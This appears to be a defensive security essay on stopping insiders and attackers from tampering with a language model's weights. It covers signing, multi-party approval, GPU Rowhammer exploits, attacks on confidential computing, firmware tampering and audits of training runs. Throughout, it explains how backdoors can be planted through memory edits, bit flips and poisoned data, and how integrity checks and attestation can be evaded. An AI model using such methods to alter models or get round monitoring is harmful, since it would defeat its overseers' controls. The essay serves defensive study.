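A public log leaves a trace when someone with signing privileges misuses them. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* argues that monitoring signing events prevents a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them. Monitoring works best when the signature is unexpected. If an administrator swaps the weights an hour before a planned release, the log will show one signature from the right account on the right day. Whoever monitors the log needs a separate record of the correct hash to detect the swap, and the servers may already have loaded the model by the time they check.

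The company could also keep a long-lived key inside a hardware device that signs data without revealing the key. Sigstore's tool supports such devices. The administrator can't copy the key, and can no longer sign once the company takes the device away. But the device signs whatever hash it receives, so an administrator who still has access to it can sign a backdoored model as easily as a clean one.

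Separating roles gives more protection because it stops one person from both altering the weights and approving the alteration. The training job could sign the finished weights, a release manager could approve them, and the administrator could install them without being able to sign anything. Someone other than the administrator has to control the servers' verification settings. Otherwise the administrator can add their own account to the list of accepted signers or turn the check off.

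The roles are separate only if the underlying permissions are separate. An automated job may have a signing identity that no human can log in to, but anyone who can edit the job's instructions can make it sign a different file. Someone with root access to the machine where the job runs could do the same by changing the weights just before the job hashes them.

### Requiring several signatures

The company can also require several people to sign. Sigstore protects its own most important keys this way. Five people each hold one key, and adding new top-level keys requires signatures from three of them. The keys stay offline, and the holders work for different organisations in different places.

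A company could apply the same rule to its models by giving five people separate keys and having the servers load a model only if at least three of the five people have signed the same list of files. Anyone can see who approved the release. Alternatively, threshold cryptography divides one secret key into shares, so that three holders can jointly produce an ordinary-looking signature without assembling the key. Existing verification programs can check this signature without modification, but it doesn't normally reveal which three people took part. Separate signatures seem better, since the company may later need to know who approved a bad model.

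If k of n people must sign, an attacker has to corrupt or deceive k of them, and the company can still release a model when n − k are away. The table gives the chance of a wrongful approval under two sets of invented assumptions. Both assume that each signer has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest, deceived or hacked. The last column adds a 1% chance that an executive orders everyone to sign and they all obey.

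| Signatures required | Signers who can be absent | Chance of wrongful approval, independent signers | With a 1% chance of an order that all obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0 | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| 2 of 2 | 0 | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 0.73% | 1.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 0.12% | 1.1% |

Requiring a second person's approval greatly reduces the risk in either case. Further signers add little protection if they would all obey the same order, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from that order.

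### Whether the signers are really independent

The case for requiring several signatures depends on the signers not failing together. They could collude, but that is probably uncommon, since each person the administrator approaches could report the attempt. They seem more likely to go along with a superior's order. A chief executive who can dismiss all five signers may need only to tell them that a release is urgent and confidential.

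At least one required signature should come from someone the chief executive can't dismiss, such as a person who reports to the board or works for an outside auditor. If any three of five signatures were enough, the executive could leave that person out and use three employees, so the servers have to require the outsider's signature specifically. The outsider can compare a hash of the weights with the training job's signed record without receiving the weights themselves. But a matching hash won't reveal a backdoor that the executive had someone train into the model. An outsider who is ill or slow can also delay an urgent fix.

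Changing the number of required signatures should also require approval from several people. Otherwise, an executive could tell one engineer to change "three signatures" to "one" in the servers' settings, and the other signers' approval would no longer be needed. Sigstore avoids this weakness by requiring three of the five existing keyholders to approve a change to the keys. Companies also like to have an emergency procedure for skipping approval, which a dishonest executive could use by falsely claiming an emergency, so using the procedure should at least alert the people whose approval was skipped.

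Honest signers can also all approve the wrong thing if they see the same false information. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which required several people to approve large transfers. The thieves had tampered with the software that displayed the transfer, so the signers approved a different transaction from the one on their screens.

Nobody can read 140 GB of weights, so a signer approving a model normally sees only a hash. If all the signers use a page that one administrator maintains, that administrator can show them the expected hash while getting them to sign a different one. Each signer should compute the hash on a separate machine and compare it with the training record. Hashing is quick, but copying the weights to several machines takes longer and gives thieves more places to steal them from.

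Ordinary software development has a precedent for requiring a second approver. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that the 2021 version of SLSA, a set of security levels for producing software, required two-party review at its highest level. Reviewers of source code can read the lines that changed, but a reviewer of weights has to rely on tests and on records of how the company produced the weights.

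### Who signs, and who checks

Model signing is new, but its tools come from Sigstore, an established system for signing ordinary software. According to Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available*, the package services Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central adopted Sigstore-signed records between May 2024 and January 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the model signing tool on 4 April 2025. The package still carried an "alpha" label that October.

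NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA signs each model with its own private key just before publication, so the signature can't reveal changes made earlier. Under NVIDIA's instructions, users download the certificate for checking signatures from the same service that supplies the models. Someone who took over that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together, although a user who already had a trusted copy of the certificate would notice.

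OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a different method, a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. The prototype signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle account as the identity. This is easy for users and makes it harder to pass off a model as someone else's. But Kaggle both stores the model and confirms who uploaded it, so an insider there might be able to sign a model in a user's name. The public log would record that signature, so the user could detect it by monitoring the log.

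These announcements count signed models, but a signature only reveals tampering if someone checks it. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) reports that checking signatures on downloaded models is still a manual step. Kliukovkin found that KServe, a widely used system for running models on Kubernetes, doesn't compare files from ordinary cloud storage with anything when it downloads them, so it will serve a model that has been altered. An operator can add a separate tool that checks signatures, but has to set it up for each service.

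The check doesn't have to slow the download much. In Kliukovkin's test, hashing 140 GB of data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to a download of about 37 minutes. Hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added 53%, because the computer had to read all the data back from a slow disk.

Kliukovkin has proposed building the signature check into KServe. In its strict mode, the system would refuse to start a model if the signature was wrong or missing, or if the checking program crashed. The settings would also name the expected model and, where possible, its version, to prevent a rollback. The KServe community was still reviewing the proposal in July 2026. The proposal assumes the service's settings are trustworthy, so it would protect against someone who controls the storage but not against an administrator who can edit those settings.

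### What the official advice asks for

CoSAI divides model signing into three levels of maturity:

| Level | What the developer signs | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic integrity | The model's files, linked to the signer's identity | The final weights |
| 2. Chained signatures | Links between the model and whatever it was made from | The final weights, linked to the signed base weights and dataset |
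| 3. Structured claims and policy | Detailed statements about how the model was made and tested, which software can check automatically | All of the above, plus test results that the servers require before loading the model |

Level 1 would reveal whether an administrator had edited the weights after someone else signed them. Level 2 would help investigators find every model that used a poisoned dataset. At level 3, a server could refuse a model that lacks a signed test result, although a dishonest tester can sign a false result. None of the levels requires a second person to approve anything, so a company could reach the highest level and still depend on one signer.

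RAND's list of security controls for model weights includes regular checks with hashes and digital signatures, role-based access, secure backups and a central inventory of models in use. It doesn't include approval by more than one person. The access controls would keep most employees away from the weights, but an administrator would still have access.

In May 2025, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and others recommended signing dataset revisions, using signature methods that can withstand quantum computers. A company could easily extend this by requiring a second signature before a new version enters training.

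### If someone breaks the signature method

That last recommendation became more pressing in late 2026. Gan and Ghodsi mention that Sigstore can sign with ECDSA, a method based on elliptic curves. Sigstore's tool also requires elliptic-curve keys when it signs with a hardware device. Someone with a large enough quantum computer could work out the secret key from the public one, then sign an altered model in the company's name without bribing or deceiving anyone.

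In December 2026, American officials urged organisations to switch to quantum-resistant methods faster because of unpublished discoveries about current cryptography. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Without the details, a company can't tell whether the discoveries affect elliptic-curve signatures.

One of the replacements, ML-DSA, is an American standard for quantum-resistant signatures that relies on hard problems about structured lattices. In November, Anthropic published a separate discovery, a faster quantum algorithm for some problems of this type. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm doesn't break ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve but still advised continuing the switch, and NIST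 said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. The *tlog checkpoint* specification for transparency logs already says that logs should sign their checkpoints with a version of ML-DSA.

Model developers therefore have reason to change methods soon, but not to stop signing in the meantime. The company could sign each release with both an elliptic-curve key and an ML-DSA key and have its servers require both signatures. A forger would then have to break two unrelated methods. An ML-DSA signature of this kind is about 2.4 KB, compared with 64 bytes for the usual elliptic-curve signature, but the difference is negligible next to 140 GB of weights.

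If someone breaks elliptic-curve signatures in 2030, a release signature that appears to date from 2026 could be a new forgery. A log entry that witnesses saw in 2026 would still be good evidence if somebody kept a copy of the checkpoint from that time, because the log's tree depends on hashes. The company should also use the new method to re-sign any old model it still uses, then set its servers to reject models signed only with the old method. If the servers still accept those models, the administrator can use a forged elliptic-curve signature, however strong the new method is.

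## Weights in memory while the model runs

A server can check every byte of the company's 140 GB of weights and still run an altered model, because the copy in memory can change after the check. To run the model, the server copies the weights from disk into main memory and then into the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs). Immutable flags, retention locks and fs-verity protect the stored files, not these copies. Hashing the weights as they load shows that the copies were correct at that moment, but the server may then run for weeks without reading the files again.

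Eclypsium, which sells hardware and firmware security, describes "an integrity gap between the trusted artifact that was loaded" and the state that produces the answers, according to International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026).

An administrator with root access can exploit the gap without any special technique. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) describes a test at Stealthium, a company that sells GPU monitoring. A malicious Python module edited a model directly in GPU memory using ROME, a method that plants a false fact by changing one matrix. An edit like this disappears when the server restarts and reloads the original weights, which limits the damage but also removes the evidence. Hashing the weight files afterward will not reveal the edit, because it changed only the copy in memory.

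### Changing memory without writing to it

Someone without permission to write to the weights may also be able to change them. Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are packed tightly in rows. If a program reads some rows often enough, charge can leak from cells in neighbouring rows and flip their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. The program never writes to the cells it changes, so the usual write permissions don't stop it. Researchers have known about Rowhammer in computers' main memory for over a decade.

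Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, showed that Rowhammer also works on a separate graphics card. They tested NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory, and flipped eight bits in the parts of the memory they attacked. A single flip cut the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56 to 80 percentage points. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, reports that accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1% in the worst case.

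A single bit can do this much damage because of how computers store fractions. The 2-byte format in these tests uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for the digits m:

weight = ± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

In FP16, a weight of 0.01234 has a stored exponent of e = 8. Flipping the first bit of the exponent changes e to 24, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. The weight becomes about 809, so large that the other numbers in the calculation have little effect on the result. Flipping the last of the ten fraction bits instead would change the original weight by less than 0.1%.

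The attack required the attacker to run programs on the same card as the victim, with the card's error correction off. The models were small image classifiers. Ruining a model's accuracy is also easy to notice, but a carefully chosen flip could be harder to notice. Li, Meng and colleagues reported in 2025 that flipping one bit can be enough to plant a backdoor in a neural network.

### From a flipped bit to root

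*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the Toronto group behind GPUHammer, attacks the GPU's page tables, which are a more useful target than the weights. A GPU gives each program its own set of memory addresses and uses a page table to translate them into physical locations. This keeps programs out of each other's data, but the page tables are stored in GPU memory too. The attack uses Rowhammer to corrupt an entry in the attacking program's own page table, and the program can then read and write all the memory on the card.

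The team used this access to steal secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library and to copy a language model's weights. They also changed one instruction in cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that does much of the arithmetic for AI models, and accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero. The weights didn't change, so hashing them in GPU memory would not have detected the tampering.

Finally, the program took over the whole computer. It corrupted data that NVIDIA's driver trusts, which let it write inside the Linux kernel and open a command line as root. This worked even with the IOMMU on, which is hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can reach. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) reports that two other teams had independently taken over the host computer from a graphics card, but only with the IOMMU off.

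All the GPUBreach tests used an A6000 with error correction off. The team found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with error correction off by default. Google paid the researchers a $600 reward for reporting the attack, and NVIDIA said it might update its security notice.

In July 2025, NVIDIA advised users to turn on error correction (The Hacker News, 2025). In August 2026, the Toronto group published *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), an attack that gets past this protection and disturbs GPU memory much more intensely than GPUHammer did. GPUHammer produced about 16 bit flips per gigabyte on the A6000, while GPUThor produced more than 114,000.

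| Card | Flips per GB, error correction off | Time to reach root, error correction off | Root with error correction on |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 1.2 minutes | Not tested |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 1.2 minutes | Not tested |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 0.6 minutes | Not tested |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 1.1 minutes | Demonstrated |

The team rented the first three cards from a cloud provider that didn't let customers turn error correction on. The paper demonstrates root access with error correction enabled only on the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says that the attack achieved this on all four cards. The A6000 attack took about four days to prepare and less than two minutes to run.

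### Whether server cards are affected

A company would probably run a 70-billion-weight model on server cards, which mostly use a different type of memory called HBM. Nobody in these studies flipped a bit in HBM on a graphics card. Lin, Qu and colleagues tried GPUThor on one HBM card, the A30, and saw no flips. They also saw none on several newer cards with other memory, including the L4, L40 and RTX 4090.

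This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that HBM is safe. The attack was tuned to the built-in defences of one generation of GDDR6 chips, and other chips may need a different pattern. The GPUHammer paper mentions laboratory tests, outside any graphics card, in which HBM2 chips were vulnerable to Rowhammer. The A100, a widely used server card, has the same class of error correction that GPUThor defeated, so an attacker who found a way to flip enough bits in its memory might get past that protection too.

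NVIDIA published new advice on 21 August 2026, and OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among American researchers, passed it on to its members. NVIDIA still recommends error correction, but now says it isn't enough on its own and that owners should also enable the IOMMU. It suggests data-centre cards for work that needs more assurance. A driver update can't fully fix the problem because the weakness is in the memory chips.

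### Why the ladder of privilege isn't fixed

These attacks may let a researcher with an ordinary login gain root access in about a minute if they can run programs on a vulnerable GPU. An AI agent that the company lets run its own code may be able to do the same, as may malicious code in a package that a training script downloads.

An administrator whom the company restricts with SELinux and kernel lockdown could also benefit from an attack like GPUBreach. Kernel lockdown wasn't designed for the kind of flaw GPUBreach used, so if the administrator is still allowed to run GPU programs, they could use such an attack to change the kernel, turn off SELinux and edit the shards.

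Protections that rely on another computer, such as cloud retention locks, withstand tampering better. The company can also keep untrusted programs off the machines that hold its weights, and give each group of users its own cards. Separate cards cost more because they sit idle when their group has nothing to run.

### Error correction

With error correction on, the A6000 stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. It can use this byte to repair one flipped bit or detect two. Three flips can look like a single repairable error, in which case the card "repairs" the wrong bit and continues with bad data.

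Lin, Qu and colleagues attacked four sections of an A6000's memory with error correction on. They caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair and one that it repaired wrongly. The wrongly repaired error went unnoticed and let them reach root even with the IOMMU on. The detected errors could also let them reach root if the IOMMU was off, because programs kept running for about 10 milliseconds before the card shut them down. Even a failed attempt can be disruptive, since every unrepairable error crashes all the programs on the card. The team caused about one such crash an hour.

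Error correction takes up 6.25% of the card's memory, or 8.75 GB for 140 GB of weights, and can slow the card by up to 10%. I think it is still worth using on any shared card, because it defeats the weaker attacks and makes the stronger ones slower and easier to notice. The company can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, which can be a sign of an attack, although the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand corrected errors.

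It doesn't restrict the administrator, though. If root writes a new value to GPU memory in the normal way, the card computes a matching check byte for it.

### Hashing the loaded weights again

The company could also hash the weights in GPU memory at intervals. The weights shouldn't change while the model is answering users, so any mismatch needs an explanation. The loading program often rearranges or converts the weights, so the server has to compute new reference hashes just after loading a verified file and send them to another machine.

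Sentry, which hashes models on the GPU, would take about 1.6 seconds to hash 140 GB at its fastest measured speed. Checking the model every minute would use less than 3% of the GPU's time, and checking it every ten seconds would use 16%. The server could avoid a noticeable pause by hashing a small part of the model every second.

An attacker may only need the altered weights for a moment. Suppose someone changes them for five seconds, while the model answers one important request, and then restores them. If checks happen once a minute at unpredictable times, the chance of catching the change is about one in twelve.

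The check also misses changes to anything it doesn't hash, and the cuBLAS attack shows that it needs to cover code as well as weights. An attacker with root access can still replace the hashing program, and one who controls the GPU's page tables might make the program read a clean copy instead of the altered memory.

### Runtime checks on weights and answers

Some checks use less computation by looking for signs of damage instead of comparing every bit. The simplest records the largest weight in each matrix when the model loads and raises an alarm if a larger one appears. This would catch the flip that turned 0.01234 into 809. It would miss most changes to a weight's digits, and probably a ROME edit, which spreads small changes across a whole matrix.

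RADAR, a research system from 2021, divides the weights into groups and keeps a 2-bit checksum for each. It recomputes the checksums while the model runs and sets every weight in a damaged group to zero. In its developers' tests on a small image classifier, it detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 malicious bit flips and added less than 1% to the running time in a simulation. Accuracy recovered from below 1% to above 69%. But a 2-bit checksum has only four possible values, so a skilled attacker who knows the method could choose changes that leave it unchanged.

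Another option is to send the model a fixed set of test prompts and compare its raw numerical outputs with saved ones. This also tests the code, so it could have caught the altered cuBLAS library. Prompts unrelated to the false fact might also reveal a ROME edit, because the edit usually shifts the matrix's output very slightly for other subjects too. The comparison only works if the server produces identical numbers every time, because differences in the order of GPU calculations can hide such a small change. The administrator could also recognise the test prompts and send them to a clean copy of the model.

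Stealthium's monitoring software records which Python code started each job on the GPU. Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium and tested the software against an attack they had set up. They say the records exposed the module that made their ROME edit to the model's weights. Detecting the changed weights themselves is still research in progress. A monitor on the same machine is only useful against the administrator if root can't switch it off.

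### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to solve that problem by keeping root out of the model's memory. The processor sets aside encrypted memory for a virtual machine and blocks access from everything outside that machine, including the host's operating system and hypervisor. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Some NVIDIA server cards, starting with the H100, can join the protected area. They block the host from reading or writing their memory and encrypt data sent between the card and the processor.

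Despite its name, this technology protects integrity as well as confidentiality, because the host can't choose what to write into the protected memory. But the company needs evidence that the protection is on and that the right software is inside it. The hardware provides this through attestation, a signed report of what it has loaded:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
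2. When the protected virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. This hash is called a measurement.
3. A key server, on a machine that the administrator doesn't control, sends the virtual machine a new random number.
4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and the version of its own firmware. The GPU produces a similar report about itself.
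5. The key server checks the signatures and certificates. It also checks that the random number is the one it sent, since otherwise someone could replay an old report.
6. It compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
7. If everything matches, it sends the key that decrypts the weights, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can read it.

The measurement usually covers the approved software but not the 140 GB of weights, so that software includes a loading program that checks the weights' hash or signature before using them. If the administrator edits the weights on disk, that check fails. If they replace the loading program with one that skips the check, the measurement changes and the key server withholds the key. The hardware also blocks attempts to edit the loaded weights from the host.

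The administrator can still tamper with the weights. Someone with a login inside the virtual machine can edit them there, so the company should build the machine without any administrator account. Whoever maintains the list of approved measurements can approve a malicious loading program, so changes to that list are a good candidate for two-person approval. Attestation describes the software as it was at start-up, so if an attacker later exploits a flaw in the serving program, a new report may still contain the approved measurement.

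Protection slows models moderately. Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, tested language models on NVIDIA's H100 in 2024 and found that protection usually slowed them by less than 10%. Most of the delay came from encrypting data on its way to the card. Large models slowed less because they spend more of their time on calculations within the card.

There isn't yet an established way to tie a particular set of weights to approved hardware. The company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the standard's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips. The demonstration therefore can't show how well the method works in practice.

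### Attacks on the memory connection

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks on confidential computing that require physical access to the server. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module. Two work on DDR4, an older type of main memory, and the third works on its successor, DDR5. SGX, which appears in the table, is an older Intel system that protects individual programs.

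| Attack | Memory | Systems attacked | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 | Read and changed protected memory on SGX; got a backdoored virtual machine through attestation on SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Extracted a chip's attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys and forged reports |

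WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the fact that these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result. An attacker who watches the connection to memory can see when a value repeats and gradually work out a secret key. Battering RAM instead interferes with the connection to send the processor to the wrong part of memory, which can include old encrypted data. The processor cannot detect that the data is out of date, so this is a form of rollback.

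For the company, a stolen attestation key is worse than one altered server. An administrator who has the key can run the model on an unprotected machine, change the weights freely and sign a false report that the machine is protected and the weights are unchanged. TEE.fail also used forged reports to get around NVIDIA's GPU protection without breaking into the GPU.

Intel and AMD both say these products are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. A software update can't fix the underlying weakness. To fix it, the processor would need to store a counter and a check value for each block of memory, and protect them with something like a hash tree. Intel's first version of SGX did this, but for only 128 MB of memory. Checking a tree at every memory access is slow, so the later server version dropped the tree in order to cover hundreds of gigabytes.

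HBM is harder to tap because it sits in the same package as the GPU and has no slot for an interposer. That protects weights already on the card, but the attestation key and the loading program still depend on the main processor. The company can reduce the risk by requiring two people to be present whenever anyone opens a server. It can also accept attestation reports only from chips in its own inventory, so that an attacker can't use a key stolen from somebody else's machine.

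### Firmware as a route to the weights

Firmware is the software built into a computer's components, and much of it runs before the operating system starts or alongside it. On 29 October 2026 Eclypsium published a report on how attackers could use firmware to change a running model. According to Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, the report describes a chain of software, firmware, memory controllers and management processors, each with some control over the model's memory. The easiest target is the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers.

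Eclypsium demonstrated two attacks on NVIDIA equipment. In one, it altered a model's weights so that the model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, an altered model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home. 商傳媒, a Taiwanese news service, reports that an attack took less than a minute and that two independent hardware experts endorsed the findings.

NVIDIA took part in the research, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), but an NVIDIA spokesperson played down the danger, telling reporters that the scenarios weren't new to the industry and that strong memory protections block this route. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Eclypsium's products monitor the firmware of AI servers and NVIDIA announced its own security platform at about the same time.

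The demonstrations show convincingly what an attacker could do with control of a privileged component. They are weaker evidence of how hard it is to get that control, which is where NVIDIA's protections matter. The company's administrator already has much of that control.

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart, monitor and repair the machine remotely. Eclypsium has warned that attackers could use flaws in the controllers of NVIDIA's DGX servers to install a lasting backdoor, and then control the models and training data on the machine. Reinstalling the operating system might not remove the backdoor, because the controller has its own storage.

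Updating this firmware is often part of an administrator's job, so a malicious update could look like routine maintenance. The company can require the manufacturer's signature on every update and give control of the management network to someone other than the administrator. Altered firmware can report a false version, so the company should also have another department use reports signed by a security chip to compare firmware hashes with the manufacturer's published values.

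## Training runs, in which the weights are meant to change

Hashing the weights in a server's memory detects tampering because those weights should stay the same while the model answers users. During training they change at every step, so the company has no fixed hash to compare them with, and marking them read-only would stop the run. An administrator could edit the weights in GPU memory halfway through, or alter a checkpoint before a crashed run resumes from it. Later steps would then change the weights again, and the final hash wouldn't reveal the edit because nobody knows in advance what hash an untampered run would produce.

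The company can check how the weights change instead. Training is a calculation, and in principle the same starting weights, data, code and random numbers always produce the same result. If a program records them during the run, someone else can repeat part of the calculation later and compare the results.

### A chain of records

Suppose the company divides its run into 1,000 segments and saves a checkpoint at the end of each. After segment i, a recording program computes

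hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, H(Wᵢ), H(Dᵢ), H(Cᵢ), sᵢ)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, Wᵢ is the full checkpoint, and Dᵢ is the training data for that segment, in the order it was used. Cᵢ is the training code with its settings, and sᵢ is the seed, a number from which the code generates its random choices. The previous entry's hash, hᵢ₋₁, links the entries into a chain. Each entry is under 200 bytes, so the record of the whole run would fit in 200 KB, although the checkpoints it describes take up 980 TB.

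Suppose the administrator gets a poisoned shard into segment 400 and later tries to hide it by replacing the data hash in that entry. This changes h₄₀₀. Entry 401 contains the old h₄₀₀, so the administrator has to correct that entry too, which changes h₄₀₁, and so on to the end of the run. Recomputing all 601 hashes takes a computer well under a second, so the chain gives no protection if the administrator holds the only copy. But if another department received h₅₀₀ at the time, the rewritten chain won't match it. The recording program should send each hash to that department or to a transparency log immediately, because an attacker can still rewrite any entries that nobody else has seen.

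In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) also sign each entry with a new key, which their program computes by hashing the previous one. The program then deletes the old key, so someone who breaks in at entry 600 can sign false entries from then on but can't replace the earlier ones.

The record should contain a seed for a standard random number generator, not a list of random numbers supplied by the trainer. One of the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described depends on a dishonest trainer choosing those numbers. Using a seed gives the trainer much less control over them, especially if someone else picks the seed.

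An intact chain shows that nobody has rewritten the record, but the record may have been false from the start. An administrator who controls the recording program can make it list the clean shard while the model trains on the poisoned one, or list edited weights as the result of training.

### Checking by replay

An auditor can test the record by repeating some of the training. To test a segment, they load the checkpoint from the end of the previous segment, check its hash, and run the recorded code on the recorded data with the recorded seed. If the result has the same hash as the next recorded checkpoint, the segment is genuine. The auditor needs a machine that the administrator doesn't control. They should choose the segments at random once the record is complete, or the administrator could tamper only with segments that nobody will check.

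Replaying the whole run would cost as much as training the model again, so auditors normally replay a sample. Suppose the administrator has tampered with 10 of the 1,000 segments and the auditor replays 100. The chance of missing all ten is

900/1000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991 ≈ 0.35

The auditor therefore catches at least one about 65% of the time. (If the auditor draws the segments without excluding repeats, the figure is 63%.)

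| Segments tampered with | Replay 100 | Replay 260 | Replay 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 26% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 99.6% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The top row matters most for the administrator, because editing one checkpoint affects only one segment. Replaying a tenth of the run would miss the edit nine times out of ten and still take about 10²³ arithmetic operations.

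Poisoned data may be easier to catch, depending on how the training program orders it. If the program reads the shards one after another, all 250 poisoned documents fall in the same segment. If it shuffles individual documents across the whole run, they end up in about 220 segments, and an auditor who replays 100 segments will almost certainly include at least one of those. The auditor needs to replay segments only if the record lists the clean shard in place of the altered one. If the record lists the altered shard, that shard's hash won't match the company's trusted list.

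### Why two honest machines disagree

An honest replay usually doesn't give exactly the same weights, although I have assumed so far that it does. Computers store most fractions approximately and round after nearly every operation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 4-byte numbers. Adding 10⁻⁶ to 10⁸ and then subtracting 10⁸ gives 0, because the small number is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10⁸ from 10⁸ first, then adding 10⁻⁶, gives the correct answer, 10⁻⁶.

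A GPU splits long sums among many small processors and often adds their results in whatever order they finish. This order can vary from run to run, and a single different bit changes the hash of a checkpoint.

Most training software has a deterministic mode that gives the same result every time on the same machine. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that the result may still differ on another type of processor. Some chips multiply and add in one operation, rounding once, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, but NVIDIA's keep them by default. Different chips can also generate different random numbers from the same seed. The number of GPUs matters too, because it can change the order of additions and the order of the training data.

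Software can force a fixed order, but this stops the processors from working in the fastest way.

| What the engineers made deterministic | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| One stage of training, the backward pass of attention | Up to 37.9% lower speed |
| Matrix multiplication when running a model | About 20% lower speed |
| Running a whole model | 61.5% lower speed at first, about 34% after more work |
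| A whole training run, identical on several makes of processor | About 5 times slower |

The first figure comes from Qiang and colleagues, who then made that stage up to 1.28 times faster by scheduling the work better. The second comes from *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). The third comes from *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) and is for Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders could check every step.

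Gensyn trained Open-1B on 400 billion tokens, using 48 NVIDIA H100 cards for about a month. Its program hashed the data, weights and other training state at each of the 80,957 steps. Hashing took about 6 seconds of a typical 28-second step, and Gensyn hopes to remove most of that time by hashing on the GPU. With hashing on, training ran nearly seven times slower than it would with ordinary optimised software. Gensyn attributes its use of only a tenth as much training text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, to this slowdown and to limited resources. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, against 31.9 for OLMo.

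Anyone can replay a step of Open-1B on a single computer. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured, one H100 card would take about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and about 2.4 years to replay the whole run, so they want many volunteers to check different steps. Auditors have to trust Gensyn's library for reproducible arithmetic, which the paper calls proprietary.

The company in the running example could probably reduce the overhead by giving its auditor the same hardware and software as the training cluster, since the results then wouldn't have to match on every make of processor. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a large Chinese model, says the model's developers made their calculations deterministic throughout training with "minimal performance overhead". They did this mainly for debugging and consistency between stages, not for outside audits, but it would also make replay much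 easier.

### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

Without exact replay, an auditor has to accept results that are merely close. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed such a scheme, mainly to settle disputes over who trained a model. The trainer keeps regular checkpoints, signatures of the training data, and a list of which examples the model saw when. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, repeats k steps and accepts the result if

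d(W′, W) < δ

where W is the next recorded checkpoint, W′ is the auditor's own result, and d measures the distance between them. The tolerance δ has to be larger than ordinary rounding noise but much smaller than the difference between two separate training runs. Someone who steals the finished weights doesn't have these records. Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from the final weights to fake them would take at least as much computing as training.

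Other researchers soon found forgeries that took less computation. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described one in which the forger invents a series of checkpoints, each less than δ from the next, and alters the training data so that it barely moves the weights. When the auditor replays a step from one checkpoint, the result is close enough to the next checkpoint for the forgery to pass.

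Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack worked only when the verification settings were lenient. One test replayed 100 steps at a time and let the weights differ by 10%, and an auditor could defeat the attack by checking shorter stretches. But the team, which included several of the scheme's inventors, then found attacks that worked across different settings and needed a fraction of the computation.

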